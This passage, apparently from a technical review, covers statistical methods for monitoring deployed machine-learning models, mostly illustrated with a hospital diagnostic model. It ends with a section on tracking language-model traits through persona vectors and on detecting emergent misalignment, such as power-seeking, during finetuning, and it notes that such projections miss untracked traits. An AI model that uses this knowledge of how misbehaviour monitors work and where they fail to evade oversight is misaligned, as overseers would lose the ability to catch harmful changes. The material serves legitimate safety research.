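The researchers also tried to predict the size of the harm from unlabelled data. They measured harm mainly with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The best predictor of harm on this measure was how far the average predicted probabilities had moved. Its typical error was 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for a guess based on the average harm from other kinds of alteration. Neither signal based on representations beat that guess. For losses in AUROC, however, the representation test gave the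 best predictions, and the shift in average probabilities did worse than the guess.

An operator therefore has to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a signal. The details of the ranking may not carry over to other models, because the alterations were artificial and the two main models were weak on this dataset, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the minimum the researchers had set in advance. The separation between change and harm is more secure, because it follows from the algebra of the output head and the researchers reproduced it with two stronger models of different designs.

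### How D3M looks for harm

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), which is meant to raise an alarm only when a shift makes the model worse. The method builds on the idea that many output heads could fit the training data about equally well. If these heads agree on new inputs, the training data probably determine the answers, while disagreement means the model's predictions depend on a choice that the training data did not determine.

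The method has three steps.

1. **Train.** The operator trains the network with a Bayesian last layer, which produces a range of plausible scores for each input instead of a single set. The deployed model's prediction uses the average over that range.
2. **Calibrate.** The operator draws a batch of m inputs from held-out data of the same kind as the training data. D3M samples K alternative sets of predictions for the batch, finds the share of inputs on which each set disagrees with the deployed model, and keeps the largest share. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
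3. **Deploy.** The operator collects m new unlabelled inputs and calculates the largest disagreement in the same way. D3M raises an alarm if it exceeds, say, 90% of the values from the calibration step.

The last step needs neither labels nor the original training data, which a hospital may not be free to keep on every device.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three public datasets with shifts known to make models worse. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm after 50 unlabelled inputs. Detectron, an earlier method based on disagreement, has to keep the training data and train more networks during monitoring.

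| Harmful shift | D3M | Test on model outputs | Detectron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from different hospitals | 69% | 46% | 82% |
| A new collection of everyday photographs | 74% | 12% | 83% |
| Lymph-node images from different hospitals | 99% | 87% | 96% |

With only 10 inputs, D3M detected 38%, 40% and 89% of the shifts. Its results on the heart data varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points at 50 inputs, which the researchers acknowledge as a shortcoming.

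One test of D3M used records from general medical wards and a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model was trained on data from before 2018 and tested on each half-year afterwards. It lost little or no accuracy, so an ideal monitor would have raised no alarms. D3M had a low false-alarm rate, lower than that of other methods. In a second test, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then received growing numbers of patients from other age groups. Its performance clearly fell, and D3M and the other methods all detected the shift.

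D3M can also miss harmful shifts no matter how much data it has. If the plausible alternative models disagree with the deployed model at least as much on the old data as on the new, D3M provably detects a harmful shift only about as often as it raises a false alarm. This can happen when the deployed model was inaccurate to begin with. Nguyen and colleagues recommend training a better model, which is hard to do for a disease with few examples.

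Rare cases also contribute little to the average disagreement, and many 50-image batches would contain none. The calibration applies to only one set of weights, so a hospital that updates its model every month would have to repeat it for each new checkpoint. An update could also leave all the plausible heads agreeing on the same wrong answer for a rare disease, and D3M would then have no disagreement to detect.

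### Missing and late data

Some of the most useful warning signs may be simple counts. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, July 2026) followed four models in clinical use at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. The table gives each model's results in validation, in its first six months of use and afterwards.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Time until the outcome is known |
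|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 3–14 days |
| C: diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | 2–8 weeks |
| D: complications, from CT and MR scans | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 7–30 days |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. At System A's final slope of 0.71, patients whose predicted odds differed tenfold had actual odds that differed only about fivefold. In Systems A and B, calibration deteriorated within months while AUROC hardly moved. Guan and colleagues describe a similar pattern in seven models of acute kidney injury, whose calibration worsened over nine years while their ranking of patients stayed stable. System D, however, had a larger fall in AUROC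 and the smallest fall in slope.

Measuring calibration still requires outcomes, but missing and late inputs are visible at prediction time. Kopanitsa found that these input problems got worse before calibration did or at about the same time. In Systems A and B, missing data increased most in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, and unfinished notes. A model may treat a missing blood result as normal and so underestimate the patient's risk.

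In System A, an increase of one standard deviation in missing inputs was associated with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope. The falls in the other three systems were between 0.21 and 0.38. Late data had a similar but less consistent association, and in System C it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Changes in the patients' demographics had almost no association with calibration in any system.

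This is good reason to monitor missing and late data, which takes little effort. It is weaker evidence that missing and late data caused the decline. Each system provided at most about 24 monthly observations, and two quantities that both drift over two years can be correlated without either affecting the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis allowed for a time trend, which reduces this risk. The study did not test a working alarm, so we don't know how many false warnings one would have produced. Averages can hide problems here too. If one small clinic's laboratory results start arriving late, the hospital's overall figures may barely change.

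Kopanitsa excluded systems that were retrained or had their threshold changed during the study, so the results are evidence about shift under fixed weights. In a continually learning model, an update might correct the calibration, or it might fit the model to a temporary fault in the data supply, making it perform badly once the fault is fixed.

### When the correct answers change

Every method described so far uses the inputs, quantities the model computes from them, or records of how they arrived. No such method can detect a change in p(y|x), the relation between inputs and correct answers, if all of these stay the same.

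Suppose 5% of images show the borderline pattern that the hospital's new diagnostic criteria reclassify as disease. The model keeps classifying it as old scarring, so its error rate rises by 5 percentage points. But the images, representations, probabilities and missing data are the same as they would have been under the old criteria. A test on any of these with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore still raise an alarm 5% of the time, however large the sample. D3M has the same limit, because Nguyen and colleagues' proof that disagreement indicates deterioration relies on the assumption that the correct answer for each input has not changed.

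Assumptions can partly make up for missing labels, but unlabelled data often cannot confirm them. The hospital's model flags 80% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy ones, so when 1% of patients have the disease, it flags 5.75% of all patients. Suppose it starts flagging 6.5%. If the hospital assumes pure label shift, meaning that diseased and healthy patients look the same as before, it can calculate that prevalence has doubled to 2%. But the model would also flag 6.5% of patients if prevalence were still 1% and the false-positive rate had risen from 5% to about 5.8%. The hospital should raise the model's predicted probabilities in the first case but probably lower them in the second.

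Changes in p(y|x) sometimes also change the inputs. For example, a new treatment may appear in patients' notes, where a test on the text could detect it. Other changes are easier to learn about from people than from a monitor, as when doctors who adopt new criteria tell whoever maintains the model. To detect the remaining changes, the hospital needs at least some labels, which it can use in sequential tests that track the model's errors as the labels arrive.

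## Measuring rare-case performance with few and late labels

Suppose specialists at the hospital re-read a random 5% of each month's images, whatever the model predicted. Of those 500 images, only about five will show the rare disease, and roughly one month in eight will have two or fewer such cases. Guan and colleagues describe the basic rule for monitoring with labels, which is to raise an alarm when performance falls more than a set amount below its level in validation. With five cases, one extra miss raises the error rate for the disease by 20 percentage points, so the rule would mostly respond to chance.

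### How many rare cases a test needs

The hospital wants a test that rarely raises a false alarm and usually detects a real loss. If the model used to miss a share p₀ of rare cases and now misses p₁, the normal approximation gives the number of rare cases needed as

n ≈ [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, z_α is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise, z_β is 0.842. The table starts from the 20% error rate in the running example.

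| Error on rare cases rises from 20% to | Rare cases needed | Time at five a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 3 months |
| 40% | 29 | 6 months |
| 30% | 109 | 22 months |
| 25% | 419 | 7 years |

The approximation is rough for small samples, and an exact calculation for the first row gives 17 cases instead of 13. The larger problem is that the hospital updates its model every month, so after 22 months the audit would have measured average performance over 22 checkpoints, most of them no longer in use.

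### Auditing where the rare cases are

The hospital can find rare cases faster by choosing which images the specialists read. Suppose it marks 1,000 images a month as suspicious because either the current model, an older checkpoint, or the referring doctor's note suggests the disease. These images include 90 of the 100 rare cases, and the model misses 10 of the 90. The other 9,000 images include the remaining 10 rare cases, and the model misses them all. If the specialists read 400 suspicious images and 100 of the others, they will see about 36 rare cases a month instead of five for the same amount of work.

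The raw error rate from this audit is too low. Almost all the audited rare cases come from the suspicious group, where the model misses 11%, while the true rate over all rare cases is 20%. To correct the bias, the hospital divides each audited case by its chance of selection:

error rate = Σ(mᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ(1/πᵢ).

The sums run over the audited rare cases, mᵢ is 1 if the model missed case i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the chance that the audit selected case i. A suspicious case had a 40% chance, so it counts as 2.5 cases. Any other case had a 1 in 90 chance, so it counts as 90. Over many months, the weighted totals average 20 misses out of 100 rare cases a month, which matches the true counts.

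The weighted estimate is very noisy, though, because the audit finds a rare case outside the suspicious group only about once in nine months. The estimate is about 11% in a typical month and jumps to about 56% in a month when the audit finds such a case.

The hospital would get a quicker warning by tracking the suspicious group separately. If an update makes the model miss nine more of the 90 rare cases in that group, the group's error rises from 11% to 21%. Detecting that increase takes about 75 cases, or two months, while a random audit would need nearly two years to detect a loss of about that size. But targeting does little to detect losses among cases that nobody suspects, which could still go unnoticed for years.

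### When labels arrive late

Label delay adds to all these times. If a biopsy or follow-up takes three months, the hospital has updated the model three times before it can score a prediction. It can reduce this problem by saving the images and running the current checkpoint on them when the labels arrive. The cases are then three months old, but the result measures the model in use. But the hospital has to keep those cases out of training, or the test will be too easy, and it already has few rare cases to train on.

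Labels that arrive quickly can also differ from those that arrive slowly. Suppose specialists confirm flagged cases within a month, but missed cases are discovered only when the patients get worse three months later. At the end of any month, the model appears to have missed none of that month's rare cases. An update that raised the share of rare cases missed from 20% to 50% would look equally good at first. To avoid this, the hospital should compare months only after each has had the same time for its labels to arrive.

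Labels can also change because doctors act on the model's predictions. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of confounding* (2022) describes a simulation in which a simple chart of the error rate raised far too many false alarms after doctors' trust in the model changed.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A 5% test has a 5% false-alarm rate only if the hospital chooses the sample size in advance and looks once. If it repeats the test each month on all the data so far, the risk of at least one false alarm grows with each look, though more slowly than with independent monthly tests because the looks share most of their data. For a two-sided 5% test, ten equally spaced looks raise that risk to about 19%, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain eventually.

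Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed this using simulated data with a known average. A standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate worked as intended when they checked it once, but when they recalculated it as new data arrived, the chance that it had been wrong at some point quickly exceeded 10%.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the looks, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. This keeps the total below 5% but soon makes each test so strict that it can hardly detect anything. In the simulations, bounds designed for continuous monitoring were tighter at every sample size.

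### A cumulative-sum chart, step by step

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, has long been used for continuous monitoring in manufacturing and medical quality control. It accumulates evidence that performance has worsened and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose the hospital wants to detect a rise in error from 20% to 50%. A missed case is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely under the higher rate, and a correctly detected one is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as likely. In the form given by Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, the chart updates its evidence M after each labelled case by

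Mₜ = max(Mₜ₋₁, 1) × Lₜ,

where Lₜ is 2.5 for a miss and 0.625 for a correct answer. Charts often add the logarithms of these factors instead, which gives the method its name. Here is how ten rare cases might go with a threshold of 100.

| Case | Result | Calculation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detected | 1 × 0.625 | 0.6 |
| 2 | Missed | 1 × 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Missed | 2.5 × 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 4 | Detected | 6.3 × 0.625 | 3.9 |
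| 5 | Missed | 3.9 × 2.5 | 9.8 |
| 6 | Missed | 9.8 × 2.5 | 24 |
| 7 | Missed | 24 × 2.5 | 61 |
| 8 | Detected | 61 × 0.625 | 38 |
| 9 | Missed | 38 × 2.5 | 95 |
| 10 | Missed | 95 × 2.5 | 238: alarm |

At case 2, the chart restarts from 1 instead of continuing from 0.6. Without this rule, years of good performance would push the evidence close to zero, and the chart would take a long time to react to a later loss.

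A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, so operators judge it by its average run length. *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks* (2022) uses this term both for the time to a false alarm and for the time to detect a change. A threshold of 100 guarantees an average of at least 100 rare cases before a false alarm, or at least 20 months at five cases a month. If the error rises to 50%, the chart needs about 20 cases on average to detect the change. The single test needed fewer cases, but it works only if the hospital knows when to start counting.

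The chart depends on the two error rates that the hospital chooses. If the error rises only to 30%, evidence on this chart tends to shrink because the detected cases outweigh the misses, so an alarm could take a very long time. A chart designed for 30% would do better but would still typically need more than two years. If the usual error is 25% rather than 20%, the guarantee against false alarms fails. Gomon and Nelissen (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, warn of both false alerts and long delays and propose a more flexible chart for medical outcomes.

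### Tracking the risk of a deployed model

Podkopaev and Ramdas's method raises an alarm only when there is good evidence that the model's average loss, which they call its risk, has risen by more than a tolerated amount ε. The operator doesn't have to guess the size of the loss in advance. The loss can be an error count or a score such as the Brier score, as long as it has a fixed range.

1. Before deployment, the operator measures the model on labelled cases and calculates an upper confidence bound U on its original risk.
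2. As labels arrive, singly or in batches, the operator updates a lower confidence bound Lₜ on the average risk since deployment. This bound is valid at all times simultaneously, however often the operator looks.
3. The method raises an alarm when Lₜ > U + ε.

If the average risk never exceeds the original risk by more than ε, the chance that the method ever raises an alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses. This guarantee is stronger than a CUSUM's. It assumes that the cases are independent but nothing about how the data shift. Late labels delay the alarm without invalidating it.

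In one experiment, a small network classified handwritten digits that the researchers had blurred, shifted or crossed with a zigzag line. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only the shifted digits consistently triggered the alarm. Shifting reduced the network's accuracy the most, although it looks like the least serious of the three changes to a human reader.

The method is slow to detect a late increase in loss because it tracks the average since deployment. Suppose the hospital has labelled 300 rare cases over five years with a steady 20% error, and then the error jumps to 50%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the true average would take 60 more cases, or a full year, to reach 25%, and the alarm would come later still. One way around this, described by Podkopaev and Ramdas, is to start a new test at every time point and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then becomes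 an average run length of at least 1/δ, like a CUSUM's. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method that detects larger increases in loss sooner.

Having few labelled rare cases also makes the estimate of the original risk uncertain. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula, gives U a margin of √(ln(1/δ_S)/(2n)) for n labelled cases, where δ_S is the share of δ that the operator allots to this step. With δ_S at 2.5% and 100 rare cases, the margin is 13.6 percentage points. The hospital's alarm would then require evidence that the error exceeds 33.6% plus the tolerance, so a rise to 30% would be too small to trigger it. With 1,000 rare cases, the margin would be 4.3 points. Newer bounds are tighter, but they can't make up for a very small sample.

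### Using unlabelled cases as well

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extend the method to operators with few labels. A second model supplies guessed labels for the unlabelled cases, and the few true labels correct the guesses. The risk estimate for each period is

(average loss using guesses, on unlabelled cases) + (average true loss − average loss using guesses, on labelled cases).

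The last part measures how wrong the guesses are, so the estimate is correct on average even if the second model is poor. The full method also adjusts how much weight the guesses get. As in a targeted audit, a small set of reliable labels corrects a larger but biased source.

The gain so far is modest. In a test on photographs with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, the risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, labels alone raised one at about step 800, and a method without labels raised none during the test. On questions put to a language model, the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530, and more accurate guesses made it earlier still. These tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter monitor would take longer to raise one. A second model that is also weak on the rare disease would help the hospital little.

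*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends risk tracking to models that keep changing. The method scores each version on the cases it handled while in use and tracks the average over versions. If labels are available, Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee still holds. This is close to what the hospital needs, but the average would still hide one bad checkpoint among many good ones.

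Schirmer and colleagues were mainly interested in models that update themselves on unlabelled inputs, so they also developed a version that uses the model's uncertainty in place of labels. On severely corrupted photographs, it raised an alarm within 25 steps for every updating method they tried. It also detected when a badly tuned model collapsed and began giving the same answer for every image.

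This version assumes that uncertainty still separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, which an operator can't check without labels. The assumption mostly held in the tests. But for methods that update only the last layer, uncertainty was too weak a signal to trigger the alarm under severe shift, so the researchers had to use a different signal. The assumption would also fail if an update made the hospital's model confidently wrong about a rare disease.

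### The cost of watching many slices

The hospital has reason to watch many slices, such as diseases, scanners and age groups, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 data streams and monitored each for up to 400 observations with a close relative of the CUSUM. In some runs nothing changed, and in others 10 or 50 streams changed after observation 100. The table compares separate charts, which do not adjust for the number of streams, with two corrected versions.

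| | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Delay with 10 changed streams | Delay with 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Threshold 100 times as high | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Threshold that falls when several streams show evidence | 3% | 85 | 77 |

The delay is the average number of observations from the change until the method had identified 80% of the changed streams. Correction made false alarms rare but increased the delay by 13% to 70%. The adaptive threshold was faster than the fixed one, especially when many streams changed, as could happen if one bad update worsened performance on several diseases. But the adaptive threshold controls the share of reported slices that are false alarms, which is a weaker guarantee than limiting their number.

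The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the number of slices. If the hospital watched 20 slices with charts like its first one, it could keep the overall false-alarm rate the same by raising the threshold from 100 to 2,000. Detecting a rise to 50% would then take about 13 more labelled cases in the affected slice, or nearly three extra months at five cases a month. The specialists would also have to divide their time among the slices, so most slices would probably get fewer than five labelled cases a month.

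Other ways of limiting false alarms have drawbacks too. Some methods control the share of false reports by raising the threshold over time, but they can be very slow to detect a late change (*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, 2026). Choosing a threshold by trial and error is also unreliable. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) ran CUSUM charts on gaps in error rates between groups of synthetic patients. False alarms and missed changes depended much more on which random cohort was generated than on the disease, so a threshold tuned on one cohort didn't transfer to another.

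If the hospital only needs to know that something has gone wrong, it can pool the evidence from all its rare slices. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's experiments, methods that raised a single overall alarm were usually faster than those that had to identify the changed streams. The hospital could use such an alarm to decide when to pay for a larger audit.

### Finding slices nobody has named

All these methods need a list of slices. Averages can hide a weak subgroup that isn't on the list, like the patients with a collapsed lung and no chest drain. To find such groups, slice discovery methods look for similar cases on which the model makes many errors.

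Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, present a method with three steps.

1. **Embed.** An encoder trained on pairs of images and text turns each image into a vector, so that images with similar content are close together.
2. **Slice.** A mixture model sorts the images into clusters. It favours clusters whose images have similar vectors, the same correct label and the same prediction, so a cluster might contain mostly missed cases of one type. A setting γ controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the vectors.
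3. **Describe.** The encoder also turns phrases into vectors, and the method picks the phrase that best matches what sets the cluster apart from its class.

The evaluation used 1,235 problems built from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one known slice on which a model did badly. In some, the slice was a rare subclass making up 1% to 10% of its class. DOMINO found the known slice in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For rare slices of photographs, its top description was the right name or a synonym in about 35% of problems. DOMINO is therefore useful for suggesting slices to examine, but a weak slice may still exist when it finds none.

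For real trained models on photographs, vectors from the model's own last layer did nearly 15 points worse than vectors from separately trained encoders. A model may handle a subgroup badly because it doesn't represent what makes the subgroup different, in which case its own vectors won't reveal the subgroup.

### Hidden subgroups in X-rays and skin images

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, used a version of DOMINO to monitor performance. They left the correct labels out of the clustering so that a hospital could sort new, unlabelled images into clusters, although measuring accuracy in each cluster still requires labels. They always used 15 clusters.

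The first experiment used chest X-rays with two kinds of artificial mark added, bright lines and a hospital tag, both more common on images with the disease. The lines were treated as known and the tag as hidden. Comparing accuracy on images with and without lines missed the much larger gaps that the tag caused. The clusters revealed those gaps without information about either mark.

They then tested the method on unaltered images, using 22,281 chest X-rays and 68,496 skin images. The X-ray task was to detect an enlarged heart. Most clusters had an accuracy of around 90%, but the method consistently found some below 60%. Accuracy had a narrower range across groups defined by recorded attributes, such as age, sex and other conditions. The clusters also matched those attributes poorly, so a hospital that checked only the recorded groups would have missed the low-accuracy clusters.

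On the skin images, the model was only 5% accurate on one cluster of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, so it must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. Because the clustering uses predictions, it may have grouped many of the model's false alarms together. The same could happen at the hospital, where the model flags 80 diseased and 495 healthy patients. If all the flagged images formed one cluster, the model's accuracy on it would be 14%, even though the model was working as usual. Before treating a cluster as a weak subgroup, an operator should check that its images share something besides the model's answer.

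### Subgroups defined by medical records

A different approach describes subgroups by recorded characteristics. In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) tested a model that predicts patient deterioration on data from 60,998 hospital stays. Their framework, AFISP, estimates the model's expected loss from 91 features, such as other illnesses, age and time of admission. It then selects the patients with the highest expected loss and searches for rules that describe them using up to three features each.

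The model's AUROC was 0.986 over all patients. In the 10% of patients for whom it performed worst, its AUROC fell below 0.944, which was the AUROC of a simpler model that the researchers used as a minimum. AFISP described 13 subgroups within that 10%. The lowest AUROC, 0.81, was for 562 patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease. Nine of the 13 subgroups were defined by more than one feature, so checking one feature at a time would have missed them.

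An exhaustive search of 34,716 combinations of up to two features found 748 weak subgroups, including all 13 that AFISP found. AFISP's shorter list is easier for doctors to review and covers most of the same patients. Adding training data from one weak subgroup improved the model both on that subgroup and overall.

Part of the gap between subgroup and overall AUROC may be unavoidable. Many subgroups consist of very ill patients, such as those with sepsis or respiratory failure, while the overall AUROC also includes easier comparisons between very ill and healthier patients. A low subgroup AUROC is therefore worth investigating, but it doesn't prove that a better model could do much better.

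### When the encoder changes the slices

In a continually learning model, slice discovery can also show improvements that haven't happened. If the hospital clusters images by the model's own representations, each update changes those representations and can move images to different clusters. Suppose a cluster contains 100 cases, of which the model gets 30 wrong. After an update, 20 of the wrong cases move to a neighbouring cluster, while every prediction stays the same. The first cluster's error rate falls from 30% to 12.5%, as if the update had fixed a weakness.

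To compare checkpoints fairly, the hospital can use a separate encoder that it never updates and keep the cluster boundaries fixed. It also has to assign images to clusters without using the model's predictions, because those also change with each update. Rules based on medical records, like AFISP's, avoid the problem as long as the hospital keeps recording the features the same way.

Fixed slices can't reveal a new kind of weakness, so the hospital would still need to repeat the search from time to time. Any slice it finds needs testing on new cases, but few of those have labels. A year of random audits provides about 60 images of the rare disease, an average of about four for each of 15 clusters.

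## Monitoring internal representations

A hospital can take months to learn from labels that an update has made its model worse at detecting a rare disease, but it can compare the model's internal representations before and after the update as soon as training ends.

### Fixed reference inputs

The procedure has four steps.

1. The operator chooses a fixed set of reference inputs and keeps them out of training.
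2. After each update, the operator runs the set through the new checkpoint and saves the representations at several layers.
3. The operator compares them, layer by layer and group by group, with those from the previous checkpoint and from an older checkpoint that handled the cases well.
4. If the change is larger than past harmless updates usually cause, the operator investigates.

Comparing the model with the previous checkpoint shows what the latest update changed, while the older checkpoint helps detect drift too slow to notice in any single month.

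Running the model on a fixed set of reference images separates changes in the model from changes in the patients. Suppose an internal feature averages 0.4 for January's patients and 0.6 for July's, and the hospital has updated the model in between. If the feature averages 0.4 on the reference images both before and after the update, the rise probably comes from a change in the patients. If it rises to 0.6 on those images too, the update is the likely cause.

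A random sample of past images would make a poor reference set because most would show common conditions. Suppose an update moves the representations of common cases by 10% of their length and those of the rare disease by 60%. If 1% of the images show the rare disease, the root-mean-square change over the whole set is 11.6%, which looks much like an ordinary update. The hospital could instead use 100 images each of common conditions, the rare disease and the winter infection, and report each group separately. The winter images have to stay in the set all year because summer updates can worsen the model's performance on winter cases.

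When the hospital buys a new scanner, it should add a new group of images instead of replacing old ones. If it replaced them, changes in the data would affect the comparison again.

The layer that feeds the output head matters most for the model's answers, while earlier layers help to locate where a change began. With language models, the operator also has to measure at a fixed position in the text, because drift can differ between positions. When Wu trained one shared set of added matrices on seven languages, representations of maths problems moved by 97% at the end of the question but by only 50% to 63% within the reference solution.

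### Three ways to compare representations

Let hᵢ be the representation of reference input i at the old checkpoint and h′ᵢ its representation at the new one. The relative root-mean-square (RMS) change, which Wu used, is

r = √(Σ‖h′ᵢ − hᵢ‖² / Σ‖hᵢ‖²).

It measures how far the representations moved but does not measure whether they moved in a direction that affects the answer. The margin identity shows that movement in that direction is what matters.

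Cosine similarity compares directions:

cᵢ = hᵢ·h′ᵢ / (‖hᵢ‖‖h′ᵢ‖).

It is 1 when the two representations point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores length, although a longer representation can produce a more extreme probability. For a single input whose length changes by a factor ρ, the two measures are related by

‖h′ − h‖²/‖h‖² = (ρ − 1)² + 2ρ(1 − c).

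With the length fixed, a cosine of 0.966 corresponds to a relative change of 26%, even though it is close to 1. In Wu's main experiment, changes in direction accounted for more than 96% of the squared drift.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) asks whether the reference inputs are still arranged in the same way relative to one another. Let X be a table of the old representations, with one row per input and one column per feature, and let Y be the same table for the new checkpoint. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

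CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the arrangement is the same apart from rotation, reflection, overall scale and a common shift. The model's output head can be sensitive to all of these.

An extreme example is an update that replaces every representation h with −h. Then Y = −X, so YᵀX = −XᵀX, and CKA stays at exactly 1 because its numerator is squared. But a fixed two-class head without a bias classifies by the sign of w·h. The update flips that sign, so every decision reverses, and a model that was 95% accurate would drop to 5%.

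The table shows how the three measures respond to this and other changes, with the same fixed head.

| Change to the representations | Relative RMS change | Cosine | Linear CKA | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse them all | 200% | −1 | 1 | All reversed |
| Double their length | 100% | 1 | 1 | Unchanged |
| Add the same vector to all | Above 0 | Usually below 1 | 1 | Some may change |
| Move each one differently, at right angles to w | Above 0 | Below 1 | Usually below 1 | Unchanged |

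The hospital faces a realistic risk that the same vector is added to every representation, which could push every patient's score below the alert threshold while CKA stayed at 1. CKA can also miss changes in a small group. For example, if 10 of 1,000 reference images show the rare disease, only about 2% of image pairs include one of them.

CKA can also fall sharply when a model improves. In Wu's experiment, training and merging separate matrices for each language gave the lowest CKA of the three methods on maths problems, 0.13, but the resulting model solved the most problems. The model with shared matrices had a CKA of 0.37 and solved the fewest.

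### Old probes and refitted probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier that an operator trains on a model's representations, for instance to detect the rare disease from one layer's activations. Applying an old probe to a new checkpoint tests whether the layer still encodes the information in the same way. Refitting the probe tests whether a linear classifier can still find the information in that layer at all. In the example with −h, the old probe would get its decisions backwards, while a refitted probe would reverse its weights and do as well as before.

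Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, used refitted probes to separate these two kinds of loss. They define representation forgetting as the fall in a refitted probe's accuracy on an old task after the network learns a new one. In one test, an image network learned five classes of photographs and then five others. Its accuracy on the first five fell from 85% to 63%, but the accuracy of a probe refitted on the last block fell by only 5.7 percentage points. Ramasesh and colleagues had earlier found a CKA of just 0.22 at that block and inferred severe forgetting.

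Probes also suggested that a wider network had kept more information about the first task, even though it was barely more accurate on that task. After ten tasks, a standard network was 20.8% accurate on the first task and one four times as wide was 21.2% accurate. Refitted probes scored 64.8% on the standard network and 70.5% on the wider one.

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (Trivedi and Melwani, 2026) reports a similar gap. After the network had learned ten tasks without any protection against forgetting, its accuracy on the first task was zero. This is worse than guessing among that task's ten classes, so the head was probably choosing newer classes. A refitted probe on the last block was still 46.8% accurate, compared with 61.6% originally. Probes on the first two blocks had improved slightly.

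The hospital should therefore keep the old probe and also fit a new one, which helps to tell shallow forgetting from deep forgetting. But fitting a new probe requires labels, and a probe with 512 inputs can fit almost any labelling of 200 images perfectly, so the hospital must test it on images that weren't used to fit it. Even if the new probe does well on those images, that doesn't show that the model itself uses the information.

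### Tracking traits in language models

Operators of language models may also want to track traits such as sycophancy, for which there is often no single correct answer to check. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations associated with such traits. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one:

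1. The researchers prompt the model to show a trait, such as malice, and separately to show its opposite.
2. A second model scores the answers, and the researchers discard those that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait.
3. They average the activations at one layer over each set of remaining answers and subtract: v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻.

To track the trait during training, an operator runs neutral prompts through each checkpoint and measures how far the average activation has moved along v since the start:

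sₜ = (h̄ₜ − h̄₀)·v/‖v‖.

A rise in the projection of the model's internal representations onto v, the direction associated with a trait, suggests that the model has moved towards that trait. The projection ignores movement at right angles to v, so it can miss changes in traits that nobody chose to track.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether these directions last. In the language model OLMo-3 7B, they could extract working vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Adding these early vectors to the activations of the finished chat model still strengthened the traits. The earliest ones had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the vectors from the end of pretraining, although two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine near zero. The result shows that an old direction can still influence a trait, but not that it still measures the trait accurately.

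Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested whether trait directions could be used to detect emergent misalignment during training. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice. Before training began, they fixed seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far it had moved along each direction. A second, much smaller model converted the seven measurements into a predicted share of misaligned answers and raised an alarm when that share exceeded 6%.

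They tested the method on 468 checkpoints from four language models, of which 217 were dangerous by the same 6% standard.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
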